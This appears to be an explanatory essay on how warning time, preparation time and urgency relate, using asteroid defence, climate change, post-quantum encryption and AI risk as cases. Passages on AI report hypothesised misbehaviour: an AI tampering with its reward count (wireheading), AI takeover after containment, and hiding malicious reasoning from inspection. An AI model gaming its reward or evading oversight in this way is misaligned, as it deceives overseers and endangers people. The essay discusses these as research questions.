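# Does a longer warning before a catastrophe make preparation less urgent?

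## What do warning time, preparation time and urgency mean?

People learn of some catastrophes long before they happen. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path years ahead, climate scientists project warming over decades, and many AI researchers expect systems that could transform civilisation, though they disagree about when. Whether a long warning makes it reasonable to start preparing later depends partly on how long the preparation takes and how much harm a delay would do. It is easy to confuse that harm with how far off the danger is.

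Warning time is the time between learning of a hazard and the moment it strikes. Planetary defence, the effort to protect Earth from asteroids and comets, has unusually clear figures for it. In *Assessing the Vera Rubin Observatory's Ability to Discover Asteroid Impactors*, Cheng, Scolnic and colleagues (2026) simulated 17,424 asteroids on collision courses to see how many the observatory would find during its ten-year sky survey. They measured warning time from the date the observatory's software links several nights' sightings into one object until impact. Among the asteroids it found, the median warning was 12.4 days for those 10 to 20 metres across and 1,218 days, a little over three years, for those above 140 metres. The three-year figure rests on only 47 objects, and every simulated asteroid struck within the survey's ten years, so no warning could exceed ten years.

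Preparation time is the time needed to put an adequate defence in place, counted from the start of work. *Defending the Earth from Long-Period Comets and Sneaky Asteroids* (Nuth, Barbee and Leung, 2018) estimates that it would take about five years to design, build, test and launch a reliable spacecraft that could intercept an asteroid or comet. Other defences take far less time. *Efficiency of a wide-area survey in achieving short- and long-term warning* (2011) sets minimum lead times that increase with the asteroid's size, from about a week for an object like the one that exploded over Tunguska in Siberia in 1908 to 30 days for a considerably larger one. Thirty days is too short to build an interceptor but might be enough to evacuate people. Preparation time therefore depends on both the hazard and the chosen defence.

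### Slack and the latest start date

Slack is how long the start of work can wait without being late:

slack = warning time − preparation time

The latest start date is the date of the strike minus the preparation time. Until work begins, slack shrinks by one year every year.

Project managers call the same quantity float. Designing Buildings' *Programme float for construction projects* gives the formula H = L − E − D, where H is the float, L is the latest a task may finish, E is the earliest it can start, and D is its duration. For a catastrophe, L is the day of the strike, E is the day of the warning, and D is the preparation time, so H is the slack.

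Slack can be positive, zero or negative. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, explains the three cases in *Definitions of Total Float and Free Float*, part of its scheduling guidance. Positive slack is how long a programme can be delayed without finishing late, zero slack means that any delay pushes back the finish by the same amount, and negative slack is time that the programme must make up. Nuth and colleagues note that astronomers discovered the comet Siding Spring less than 22 months before it passed 135,000 kilometres from Mars. If it had been heading for Earth with the same notice, the slack for a five-year interceptor project would have been negative by more than three years, even if work had begun on the day of discovery.

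The stages of a project also share their slack, or float. GAO points out that any activity in a sequence can use it, and warns managers not to treat it as a reserve for things going wrong. If a team uses up a year of slack by waiting to start, it won't have that year to recover when a test fails halfway through.

Now suppose that hazard A is 30 years off and an adequate defence takes 28 years of work. Hazard B is 5 years off and its defence takes 1 year. A has 2 years of slack and B has 4, so work on A must start first, even though B strikes 25 years sooner. (The computer scientist Stuart Russell has made a related point about an asteroid due decades from now.)

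This assumes that different teams can work on the two hazards at once. If one team has to do both jobs, one after the other and without interruption, it should do B first. B's defence is then ready after year 1 and A's after year 29, both in time, and work on A still begins well within its 2 years of slack. If the team started with A, B's defence would not be ready until after year 29, which is too late. Slack determines the latest safe time to start a job, but not how to share people between jobs.

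### Where slack fails as a measure

The subtraction depends on an estimate of preparation time, and people often get such estimates wrong. GAO's *Best Practice 7* lists unrealistic durations among the errors that make float misrepresent a schedule's flexibility. These errors matter most when the job is long. If the work on A takes 10% longer than planned, it needs 30.8 years and finishes late even if it starts today. The same 10% error adds about five weeks to B, whose defence could take five times as long as planned and still be ready. A's 2 years of slack are a comfortable margin only if we can trust the 28-year estimate to within about 7%.

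The date of the strike may be unknown too, as it usually is with AI timelines, which are estimates of when transformative AI (AI capable enough to change a whole civilisation) will arrive. In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord holds that there is too little evidence to pin that date down, and that we can plan without waiting for more. Suppose that a defence takes 28 years and the danger is equally likely to arrive at any moment between 20 and 40 years from now. The average date is 30 years off, so the average slack is 2 years, just as for hazard A, but the actual slack could be anywhere from minus 8 years to plus 12. There is therefore no single latest start date. There is a 40% chance that it is already too late to start, and each year of waiting adds another 5 percentage points for the first 12 years.

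Some defences are also never complete. *Climate tipping points*, by Lenton, Rockström and colleagues, discusses thresholds beyond which parts of the climate system, such as an ice sheet, go on changing even if the original pressure stops. They argue that the time left to prevent some tipping may already have shrunk towards zero, while reaching net zero emissions would take at least 30 years. Slack is then about minus 30 years, but they conclude that the effort is still worthwhile, because the speed of the damage depends on how far warming goes. An ice sheet's collapse could take ten thousand years at 1.5°C but less than a thousand above 2°C. Each year of earlier work therefore helps, but slack doesn't measure how much.

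### Urgency as the expected loss from delay

A more general measure handles all of these cases. Urgency is the expected loss from putting off the start of preparation by a given time, such as a year:

urgency = expected loss if work starts in a year − expected loss if work starts now

Slack determines urgency in the special case where a defence prevents all of the damage if it is ready in time and none otherwise. A year's delay then matters only if the latest start date falls within the coming year, and urgency equals the damage multiplied by the probability that it does. If the warning and preparation times for hazard A are certain, a one-year delay adds no damage, but a three-year delay means that the defence prevents none of it. A three-year delay on hazard B still adds no damage. For the danger that may arrive at any time between 20 and 40 years from now, a one-year delay starting today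 raises the expected damage by 5% of the total. Climate change is different because more work always helps, so every year of delay adds damage, however late it already is.

Under this definition, an all-or-nothing defence has zero urgency if its slack is certainly negative, because starting today would fail just as surely as starting next year. That seems right only if planners then look for a quicker defence, whose urgency may be very high. The definition also covers only the loss from waiting. Waiting may save money or bring better information, and anyone deciding when to start has to weigh those gains against the loss.

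Lenton and colleagues define urgency differently, as a ratio: the reaction time divided by the time left in which to intervene. They multiply it by risk, meaning probability times damage, to obtain a measure of emergency:

E = p × D × τ / T

Here p is the probability, D the damage, τ the reaction time and T the time left. When τ/T exceeds 1, control is lost, which is the same condition as negative slack. The ratio is 28/30, or 0.93, for hazard A and 1/5, or 0.2, for B, so A is again more urgent. But the two measures can disagree. A hazard 2 years off that needs 1 year of work has less slack than A (1 year against 2) but a much lower ratio (0.5 against 0.93). The ratio is the better guide to how far one can underestimate the length of the work and still finish in time. It is a poor guide to the harm another year of delay would do, since it keeps rising after it is too late to finish the work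 and grows without limit as T approaches zero.

The formula separates urgency from importance, which is how much is at stake. A disaster that would destroy a city in 40 years, but that 5 years of work would reliably prevent, is important but not yet urgent. The expected-loss definition separates the two less cleanly, because the damage is part of the loss. Importance sets an upper limit on urgency, because a delay cannot cause a loss greater than everything at stake.

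Urgency also differs from nearness in time, as hazards A and B show. The date of the strike may not be the right date to count back from. Daniel Kokotajlo's *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* argues that people working to reduce the risk from AI should care about the day they can no longer reduce it much, possibly years before any AI holds political power. In one example, a developer has a superhuman system still under containment, nobody knows how to make such a system safe, and rival developers are about to build their own, too soon for anyone to persuade them of the danger. The AI might take years more to seize power, but by then nobody can prevent it. Kokotajlo grants that people might lose their influence gradually over several years. In that case, any single cut-off date is an approximation, and the expected loss from each year's delay describes the situation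 better.

### What a warning contains

Learning that a hazard exists is different from learning when it will strike or what form it will take. The asteroid simulations count warning time from when several sightings are linked, which establishes that an object is there, but someone still has to work out that it will hit. A telescope can also record an object without producing a warning. The simulated survey missed 12 asteroids above 140 metres. Cheng and colleagues attribute about 83% of these misses to failures of linking, in which the telescope had detected the object at least once but without enough well-spaced sightings for the software to recognise it.

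In April 2024, NASA and the US Federal Emergency Management Agency ran an exercise about a hypothetical asteroid with a significant chance of hitting Earth in about 14 years (NASA, *Planetary Defense Interagency Tabletop Exercise 5 After-Action Report*, 2024). The date of the possible impact was fairly clear, but the asteroid's size and the damage it might do were highly uncertain, and no telescope would be able to observe it for the next seven months. Many participants wanted more information as soon as possible, but doubted that anyone would fund a mission to collect it without a firmer understanding of the risk.

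A hazard can also take a different form depending on when it occurs. EA Forum's *Timing of existential risk mitigation* gives the example of climate change, where very large impacts within the next decade would probably come from unforeseen feedback effects, while later ones could come from the steady accumulation of warming. Someone who knows only that climate change is dangerous does not yet know which of these to prepare for.

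### Several defences against one hazard

Prevention stops a hazard from striking, protection reduces the harm when it does, and recovery restores what it has damaged. Each takes a different amount of time to prepare, so a single hazard can have several latest start dates. The National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) matches defences against asteroids to warning times. Shelter and evacuation can help against a threat of any size on very short warning. Ramming the asteroid with a heavy spacecraft or setting off a nuclear explosion nearby requires years to decades of warning. A "gravity tractor", a spacecraft that stays close to the asteroid and slowly pulls it off course with its gravity, usually requires decades.

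Given those ranges, the 14 years in the exercise may already be too short for the gravity tractor. A ramming mission may have some years of slack or none, and evacuation planners probably have more than a decade of slack. Recovery is harder to place because much of the rebuilding can begin only after the strike, while food reserves or copies of vital records have to exist beforehand.

NASA found that discussions of what to do paid too little attention to when each space mission would need a go/no-go decision. It recommended identifying those decision points and writing down criteria for when an option is no longer viable, which amounts to a list of latest start dates. Participants also found that the timetables for space missions and disaster planning depend on each other more than they had realised. For example, an evacuation planner would want the size estimate that a reconnaissance flight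 could supply.

### Three possible answers

A longer warning might make preparation less urgent. If the preparation time stays the same, each extra year of warning adds a year of slack, and people with 20 years of slack may lose very little by working on something else this year.

Another answer is that a longer warning changes only which kind of preparation should come first. On this view, some preparation is always worth starting now, and the length of the warning helps determine whether it should be direct work on the defence itself or capacity building, such as training people to do that work later. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord treats the value of work as dependent on when people do it, with some kinds worth more early and others worth more late. The EA Forum entry gives reasons to favour near risks and reasons to favour distant ones. People understand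 near risks better, and nobody else will be able to act on them in time. Distant risks may be larger, and capacity built now could increase the total effort against them.

A longer warning may do either or both of these things, depending on the slack and the task. Thirty years of warning leaves 27 years of slack for a defence that takes 3 years to prepare, but only 2 for one that takes 28. Even within the 28-year project, some tasks could wait a decade while others would have to begin almost at once.

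## Why might a distant date be no reason to wait?

In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), Stuart Russell asks whether people who discovered a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069 would wait until 2068 to start working on a solution. He thinks they would start a worldwide emergency project at once, "because we can’t say in advance how much time is needed". The asteroid is an analogy for AI far more capable than people, which some of his fellow researchers considered too distant to worry about. Russell argues that the right time to start worrying depends on how long a solution takes as well as on when the problem arrives.

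In his book *Human Compatible*, Russell tells a similar story about aliens, which TIME retold in a profile of him. A superior civilisation emails humanity to warn that it will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and gets an automatic reply saying that humanity is out of the office and will respond when it returns. The story is closer to AI than the asteroid is, because the aliens give a range instead of a date and nobody knows what they will do. But it is less helpful as a guide to action, because it is hard to say what the first year's work should be, even though the automatic reply is clearly foolish.

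Hardly anyone who thinks it too early to prepare for a distant danger proposes waiting until the final year, so the dispute is about whether to start now or at some point in the decades before 2068. The case for starting now depends on how little we know about the preparation time. Suppose it is equally likely to be anything from 5 to 60 years. The average is 32.5 years, which would have left 17.5 years of slack in 2019, but there would also have been an 18% chance that it was already too late. Each year of waiting adds nearly 2 percentage points, so a ten-year delay doubles the risk to 36%.

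Starting work is also the main way to find out how long it will take. Engineers who have spent two years on designs can judge much better whether the whole job needs 8 years or 40. Even a planner who hopes to wait would therefore want to fund those two years of design work first.

### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher then at the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the best-known reply to worries of this kind in early 2015. He told Splinter in *The case against killer robots* that he doesn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he doesn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He granted that a Martian colony might one day be crowded and polluted, and people might die there. He said AI might turn evil too, perhaps in hundreds or thousands of years, but that was so far off that "I don’t know how to productively work on that".

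Ng also thought worrying early did harm. In an answer that HuffPost republished as *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat To Humanity*, he complained that fear of killer AI was already leading policymakers to spend resources on an imaginary problem. He wanted more attention given to the jobs AI would displace.

Russell replies that the Mars analogy is false. Nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies and governments already put enormous resources into making AI more capable. He suggests that a better comparison is a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe there.

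That is a good answer to the suggestion that the danger is fanciful, but a weaker one to Ng's claim about productive work. People planning a Martian colony know that humans need oxygen, so they can start on that problem today. Ng could reply that in 2015 nobody knew what the equivalent problem was for AI.

The "too early" view does not depend on Ng's timescale of centuries. If dangerous AI will run on methods that nobody has invented yet, today's safety researchers may be studying the wrong kind of machine. Their successors could examine the real one, and might do in a year what would now take ten. In the meantime, today's researchers could work on harms that AI is already causing. Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, held a similar view, according to a reader's summary in the forum thread *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* (UFAI stands for "unfriendly AI"). He expected important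 issues to arise once human-level AI was near, and thought that people should discuss them but not act yet.

AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists a bolder version among the arguments people give against a slowdown. If safety work is best done just before someone builds the risky system, the best strategy might be to get as close to dangerous AI as possible, then stop and do that work.

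Both versions depend on people noticing when it is time to start. The bolder one also requires that every leading developer be able and willing to stop at that point, and that the pause last until the safety work is done. Someone who doubts any of this has a reason to start sooner, even if they agree that later work would be more efficient.

### The argument in four premises

Russell's argument, spelled out, rests on these premises:

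1. The harm would be grave.
2. The preparation time is unknown and may be long.
3. Nobody can undo the harm of being late.
4. People can do useful work now.

Early work takes resources and may turn out to be useless, so the harm has to be grave to justify it. The harm from the asteroid is also certain unless someone prevents it, which is not true of AI. Any doubt about whether the danger is real reduces the expected loss from delay in proportion. Preparing for a 10% chance of catastrophe is a tenth as urgent as preparing for a certain one, but may still be very urgent.

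The asteroid is a poor illustration of an unknown preparation time, because engineers can roughly estimate how long deflection would take. If an interceptor takes five years, as Nuth and colleagues estimate, an asteroid due in 2069 would have left about 45 years of slack in 2019. An early start would still be sensible, since tests can fail and some methods of deflection take longer. With AI, there is almost no basis for an estimate, because nobody has ever made sure that a system far more capable than people is safe. But this uncertainty is a reason to start fifty years ahead only if there is a real chance that the work takes decades. If everyone could be sure that it took less than ten years, not knowing whether it took two or nine would be no reason to start so early.

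When a harm can't be undone, starting research too late is a worse mistake than starting too early. A programme that starts too early wastes some money, and its funders can close it, but one that starts too late can't recover the missing years. Starting early can also commit people to a bad approach, and Ng would add that it draws attention away from workers who are losing their jobs. These drawbacks are small compared with extinction, but they may not be small compared with a harm from which people could recover.

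Some invented numbers show how much depends on whether useful work is possible now. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, a 1.8% chance that a year's delay makes the defence late (as in the asteroid example), and a 5% chance that a defence ready in time prevents the catastrophe. Multiplying these gives a chance of about 9 in 100,000 that the delay allows a catastrophe that would otherwise have been prevented. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, the expected loss from a year's delay is roughly 700,000 lives. That figure is not a reliable estimate, but it is large even though the danger is uncertain. Ng in effect puts the 5% at about zero, which makes the expected loss about zero whatever the other numbers are.

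Dropping the assumption that the threat has a known form weakens the argument more. An asteroid is a rock on a path astronomers can calculate, so engineers know what they have to push. If nobody knows what form a danger will take, an emergency project to build one particular defence could easily build the wrong one. The case for an early start then covers only finding out what the danger might look like and working on problems that would arise in almost any form of it.

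### What could anyone usefully do in 2015?

The blogger Scott Alexander argued in 2015 that AI had problems of that kind. His Slate Star Codex essay *No Time Like the Present for AI Safety Work* begins with a short case for taking AI risk seriously. He predicted that people would eventually build human-level AI, and later AI far above that level, which would become so powerful that human survival would depend on its goals being aligned with ours. He was more than 95% confident in each of these predictions, but only about 50% confident that useful research was already possible and that people should do it immediately instead of waiting for a clear need.

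His readers mostly accepted the predictions but rejected the call for early work. Their main objection was an analogy with computer hacking. If Alan Turing had tried to solve hacking in 1945, he might have advised people to lock their punch cards in a box, away from German spies. The readers suspected that AI safety research done in 2015 would later look just as silly.

Alexander replied that the task in 2015 was to work out what kind of problem people faced, and he gave three examples. He said nobody was proposing to write a conscience then for a machine built in 2075.

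One problem is wireheading. People given a button that stimulates certain brain regions through electrodes may press it thousands of times an hour and neglect everything else. An AI that learns from a reward signal might do something similar. If its reward depends on a count of cancers cured, and it is capable enough, it could change the count instead of curing anyone.

Another problem comes from Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of hell makes it prudent to believe in God. A machine that weighs outcomes by multiplying their probability by their size would be open to the same reasoning, so anyone could control it by threatening a large enough punishment, even if the threat was very unlikely to be carried out. Most people ignore such threats, but Alexander knew of no general explanation of how to do this while still using the mathematics for ordinary decisions.

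A machine might also follow its instructions too literally. If told to end world hunger, it might kill everyone who is hungry. It may well understand that people didn't mean this, but its designers would have to make it act on that understanding, and people disagree about how to balance values such as safety and freedom.

These examples partly answer the Turing analogy. They apply to very broad classes of machine, so researchers didn't need to know the design of future AI to study them. They are also not obvious, and people discovered them by thinking, without a dangerous AI to examine. Alexander would have been very surprised if future AI used neither reinforcement learning nor formal decision-making. But he conceded that the answers found so far were at a much lower level than the big questions. His examples are therefore a stronger argument for starting early on identifying problems than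 for starting early on solving them.

Identifying a problem early is worth most when the people who come later would be likely to miss it or short of time. Alexander argued that a design that behaves well at low intelligence may fail only when the system becomes intelligent enough to exploit its flaw, just as mammals needed no defence against heroin until humans learned to make it. Tests on weaker systems would then be falsely reassuring. He also argued that AI might pass from human level to far beyond it in days or months, leaving little time for experiment.

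Alexander's remaining reason was that hard problems tend to overrun. A survey of AI researchers had given a median date of 2040 for human-level AI, then 25 years away, while philosophers had been discussing Pascal's Wager for 345 years without finding a general solution. In 1956 a group of leading AI researchers allowed two months to teach computers to understand human language. These cases show that estimates of preparation time can be wrong by decades, but not that they typically are, since Alexander chose problems he already knew to be hard.

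Many comments on the essay were about whether powerful AI would be dangerous at all. One reader argued that an AI would need luck as well as intelligence to overpower humanity. The same reader proposed an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions and whose reasoning its makers could inspect, and thought people could ask it how to build a safe AI. Others replied that programmers can already hide malicious code from experts, and that checking a complicated chain of thought might take more work than the answer would save. Another reader found the story religious in tone and considered humanity the greater threat to itself, but agreed that it was a good idea to think about the problem now. Alexander asked only for more philosophers, mathematicians and neuroscientists to work on AI safety, not for civilisation's entire resources.

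### Encryption and Mosca's inequality

A case from computer security also goes against the Turing analogy. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published a method by which a quantum computer, a machine that calculates with quantum states, could quickly find the prime factors of very large numbers. RSA, one of the main systems for encrypting internet traffic, is secure only because ordinary computers can't find those factors quickly. No quantum computer was remotely large enough to run the attack at full scale in 1994, and none is today. Yet cryptographers knew exactly what form the attack would take and could design replacements on paper. Jacobs reports in *Google research shows quantum computers could break RSA encryption sooner than expected* that the US standards agency NIST released quantum-resistant algorithms in 2024, thirty years after Shor's discovery.

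Organisations now have to install them. It might seem that they can wait until shortly before a code-breaking machine exists, but an eavesdropper can record encrypted messages today, store them and read them once the machine is ready. Michele Mosca, a mathematician who works on quantum computing, expressed the problem as an inequality. There is a problem now if

X + Y > Z

where X is the number of years the data must stay secret, Y is the number of years needed to change the systems, and Z is the number of years until a quantum computer can break the old encryption.

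Suppose messages must stay secret for 10 years (X), changing the encryption takes 8 years (Y), and the machine arrives in 15 years (Z). If the change starts today, the last message under the old encryption goes out in year 8 and must stay secret until year 18, 3 years after the machine arrives. The change should therefore have started 3 years ago. The warning time (Z) exceeds the preparation time (Y) by 7 years, but that slack is 3 years shorter than the 10 years of secrecy required.

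The work is still worth doing when it is late. Messages sent before year 5 are safe, because their secrets expire before the machine arrives. A message sent in year 6 loses one year of secrecy, and one sent in year 8 loses three. If the organisation sends messages at a steady rate and keeps the old encryption until the change is complete, the total loss is 4.5 years of secrecy multiplied by the number of messages it sends per year. Starting another year later raises the 4.5 to 8. The work is therefore more urgent than it was when the organisation was on time, and its urgency keeps rising for some years.

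The answer also differs between kinds of data. A payment system that only needs to confirm who is making a payment at that moment has an X of about zero, so with the same Y and Z it has 7 years of slack. Medical or diplomatic records may have to stay secret for decades, which makes their X much larger. Computer Weekly's *Noisy quantum hardware could crack RSA-2048 in seven days* describes an industry roadmap under which organisations would assess the same three quantities: how long the change will take, the shelf life of their data and the likely date of the threat.

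The date is the least certain of these, and recent research has made it look nearer. In 2019 Craig Gidney of Google and Martin Ekerå estimated that factoring a 2,048-bit RSA number would take 20 million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, and eight hours. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (Gidney, 2025) reduced the estimate to fewer than a million qubits and less than a week, without assuming better hardware. Both estimates assume an error rate of 0.1% per operation. The saving came mainly from approximate arithmetic that needs less memory and from more compact ways of protecting the calculation from errors.

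Several newer estimates are even lower, but most of them assume a different type of machine. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, October 2026) gives an estimate of 22,593 qubits and 3.14 days. It relies on cat qubits, a design that strongly suppresses one of the two main types of error, and assumes that the suppressed type occurs about once a century or less. No one has measured a rate close to that low. If the error occurs about once an hour, the estimate rises to about 45,000 qubits. Most of the researchers work for Alice & Bob, a company that develops cat qubits, and the study has not been peer reviewed, according to ScienceAlert's *Encryption That Protects Your Bank Account Could Fall to a Quantum Computer*.

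A March 2026 study, described in Live Science's *Quantum computers need just 10,000 qubits*, estimates that a quantum computer using single atoms as qubits could break RSA-2048 with 26,000 of them in about seven months. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) discusses another design, Pinnacle, which would need fewer than 100,000 qubits and nearly a month. It warns that Pinnacle depends on very demanding connections between qubits and on error-correcting codes that researchers have not yet simulated extensively.

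Quantum computers may break elliptic-curve encryption, which protects Bitcoin among other things, before they break RSA. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026) cites an estimate that breaking it would take fewer than half a million qubits and a running time of minutes on conventional superconducting hardware. The researchers who made the estimate withheld the details of the attack and published only a proof that it has the properties they claim. Another group openly published a comparable construction in June 2026.

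These figures are estimates of how many qubits are needed, not of when they will be available. Jacobs (2025) reports that IBM's Condor chip has 1,121 qubits and that IBM aims to build a 100,000-qubit machine by 2033. That is more qubits than several of the new estimates require, but they would be a different kind of qubit, and the error rate matters as much as the number.

Mosca's inequality makes the official timetables look less generous. According to Jacobs, NIST has recommended phasing out vulnerable systems after 2030, and Computer Weekly reports that regulators are pressing financial institutions to replace RSA-2048 by 2035. A bank that finishes in 2035 and holds data that must stay secret for ten years is safe only if nobody has a code-breaking machine before 2045.

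Encryption also gives a reason to start early, but a different one from Russell's. The preparation time is roughly known and the defence exists. The work is urgent because an eavesdropper can record encrypted messages years before there is a quantum computer that can decrypt them. The warning can also shorten while people are still preparing, as it did when the estimated requirements for an attack fell before anyone had built the hardware.

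### When "long" came to mean ten or twenty years

AI timelines have shortened as well. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, described the change in an April 2025 post on her newsletter *Rising Tide*, titled *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*. Before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, Toner recalls, people with "short" timelines thought that extremely advanced AI might arrive within 10 or 20 years. They wanted to start preparing right away because preparation could take years or decades. People with "long" timelines saw no sign that it would arrive in the next 30 years and thought preparation was a waste of time. As late as 2016, one writer used 8,500 words to justify a greater than 10% chance of advanced AI by 2036.

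Toner considers that a sensible debate. But as Ord summarises her argument, many firm believers in long timelines now expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years, which used to count as a short timeline. One of his examples of someone with a long timeline is Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, whose median date for the full automation of remote work is 2045. Ord also points to the forecasting site Metaculus, where the average forecast for human-level AI fell from about 50 years away to about 5 over five years.

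A reader of Toner's post objected that timelines had shortened only within tech circles. Two months earlier, someone had asked a room of computational physicists whether AI could soon replace them, and they had laughed and answered "not in our lifetimes". The reader wrote that the physicists might know too little about current AI, or that AI researchers might know too little about physics. Forecasts can also lengthen again. But many of the long expert timelines that once supported the "too early" view have since shortened.

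Ng's version of the argument works only if the date is very distant. He was still speaking of hundreds or thousands of years when Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) reported his views. Suppose, as an illustration, that preparation takes between 5 and 60 years. With 300 years of warning, waiting a year does not make an adequate defence less likely. With 10 to 20 years of warning, there is a 73% to 91% chance that it is already too late for an adequate defence, and each further year of waiting adds nearly 2 points. Ng's doubt that early work can be productive is probably weaker too, because AI that arrives in ten years is more likely than AI that arrives in 300 to resemble systems that researchers can already study.

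A long timeline alone no longer justifies waiting. Someone who expects human-level AI in 2045 can still think it too early to start, but only if they also believe that making it safe will take well under twenty years, or that nothing anyone does now would help.

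## What is gained by waiting?

People who put off preparing for a danger may learn in the meantime that it isn't real, or that a different defence would work better. The defence may also get cheaper. This is a better case for waiting than Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars, because it doesn't assume that the danger is centuries away or that early work is useless.

### Nearsightedness

In his 2014 essay on the timing of work, Ord describes people as nearsighted about time. The further off a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take, how likely it is and what would help against it. He gives the example of someone who considers AI the largest risk to humanity and spends ten years on ways to make self-improving AI safer. She might later find that another risk mattered more, that she had picked the wrong part of the AI problem, that mainstream AI researchers would have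 done the work anyway, or that regulation was more important than research. Ord blames her for exposing herself to bad luck that she could have avoided by doing the work later, though not for failing to foresee what she later learned.

He thinks it quite plausible that specific research done now is worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. He gives no calculation, but a figure like that is easy to reach. Suppose there is a 50% chance that she is working on the right risk, a 50% chance that her approach suits that risk, and a 50% chance that nobody else would have done the work anyway. Multiplying these gives one in eight. If later researchers had no such doubts, and better tools let them work twice as fast, her ten years of work would be worth a sixteenth of what they would be worth later. That assumption is too harsh on early work, because later researchers will have doubts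 too. If each of their three chances is 80%, early work is worth about an eighth as much as theirs.

The comparison matters most to people who can choose when the work happens. A foundation can save its money and fund research in ten years, but a mathematician about to retire can't save her labour, so her work is still worth doing now, even at a tenth of the value. Ord also rejects holding all research back until the last possible year, partly because some of it must be done in successive stages. He makes further exceptions for early research that shows whether a risk is credible, wins the subject academic respect, or keeps supporters interested in a cause that would otherwise remain abstract.

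His guess was also tied to a date. He relied on a survey of experts whose median estimates put roughly human-level AI 25 to 35 years away. Someone who now expects such AI within five years should have a clearer view of it than Ord had in 2014, and has much less "later" in which to do the work. The penalty for starting now should therefore be smaller, though Ord doesn't say how quickly it shrinks as a threat approaches. (The economist Robin Hanson has also argued that people can do AI safety work too early.)

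### Option value

Ord's researcher doesn't know which work will help. People may also not know whether they need a defence at all, in which case they may gain by keeping the choice open until they know more. Economists call this gain option value. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, developed the idea in 1974 for irreversible decisions, such as building on wild land. Since the owner can't restore the wilderness after building, waiting a year keeps both choices open.

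Suppose a threat is 30% likely to be real. A defence costs 10 now, or 25 later, when everyone will know whether the threat is real. Waiting costs 7.5 on average, because there is only a 30% chance of having to pay the 25. That is 2.5 less than acting now, and this saving is the option value in this example.

If late action also has a 10% chance of failing, with a loss of 1,000, then waiting costs 25 plus an expected loss of 100 when the threat is real. The chance that it is real is 30%, so the expected cost of waiting is 37.5, and acting now for 10 is much better.

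The general rule is to wait if

p × (C + q × L) < c

where p is the probability that the threat is real, C the cost of acting later, q the probability that late action fails, L the loss if it does, and c the cost of acting now.

For catastrophes, q × L usually determines whether to wait. With the other numbers unchanged, waiting is worse if q exceeds about 0.8%, or 1 in 120. If the loss L is 1,000,000 instead of 1,000, the threshold falls to 1 in 120,000, and whether the defence costs 10 or 25 hardly affects the choice.

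Even an enormous loss is a reason to hurry only if delay makes it more likely. The example assumes that early action never fails. If it fails 9.5% of the time, acting now costs 10 plus an expected loss of 28.5, for a total of 38.5, and waiting is again better at 37.5. The q in the rule should therefore be the extra chance of failure that the delay causes. With that correction, p × q × L is the urgency of the work.

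The rule also assumes that people learn something by waiting. If they learn nothing and still have to act, they spend 25 instead of 10 and gain nothing from the delay.

### Apophis

Astronomers discovered the asteroid Apophis in 2004. According to NASA, they first calculated a 2.7% chance that it would hit Earth in 2029, then ruled out that impact after finding the asteroid in old images. An impact in 2036 remained possible, but only if Apophis passed through a "keyhole" near Earth in 2029, a region only about 600 metres wide where Earth's gravity would bend its path just enough to make it hit Earth seven years later.

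The 2006 white paper *Threat Mitigation*, by Schweickart, Chapman and colleagues, compared the push needed at different dates to prevent Apophis from hitting Earth. Before 2020, changing the asteroid's speed by as little as 0.0000005 metres per second would be enough. After 2029, it would take about 0.05 metres per second, or 100,000 times as much. The difference is so large because an early push only has to make Apophis miss the keyhole, while a late one has to make it miss Earth, which has an effective width of 27,600 kilometres when its gravity is included.

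Even in about 2027, a one-tonne gravity tractor could have made the early deflection in 20 days with some 10 kilograms of fuel. Schweickart and colleagues compared the mission with Deep Space 1, a probe that had cost less than $150 million including the launch.

Schweickart and colleagues described a plan to wait before launching anything, even though the case for acting early seemed very strong. The defence was cheap, and being late could do enormous harm. Under the plan, which came from Steve Chesley of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, astronomers would keep tracking Apophis until 2013. If an impact was still possible then, a spacecraft would carry a radio transponder to the asteroid so that they could measure its orbit more precisely. They could then decide whether to launch a deflection mission in 2021.

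Astronomers did not need the transponder to rule out an impact by Apophis. On 10 January 2013 NASA announced that they had effectively ruled out the 2036 impact, using telescope observations from 2011 and 2012 and new data from the asteroid's distant flyby the day before. In March 2021 radar observations let them rule out an impact in 2068 as well. A deflection mission would have been unnecessary, though very cheap for a planetary defence.

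Waiting worked because the answer came eight years before the planned launch date of 2021, while the cheap defence was still available. Preparation had to be timed to that launch rather than to the possible impact in 2036, because anyone who had counted back five years from the impact would have started in 2031, when the cheap defence was already gone. Astronomers also had to keep observing while they waited. If Apophis had been heading for the keyhole, even good tracking from Earth would have left its position in 2029 uncertain by about 30 kilometres, and the calculated chance of an impact would have been no more than 1 in 125 when the decision was due. Better information would have required the transponder, which someone would have had to pay for and launch years earlier.

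### Cutting emissions now or later

Most dangers have no known date when the uncertainty will end or when delay will suddenly become more harmful. With climate change, the harm from delay grows gradually, and nobody knows exactly how much warming is too much. In the 1990s, this led to a dispute about when to cut emissions.

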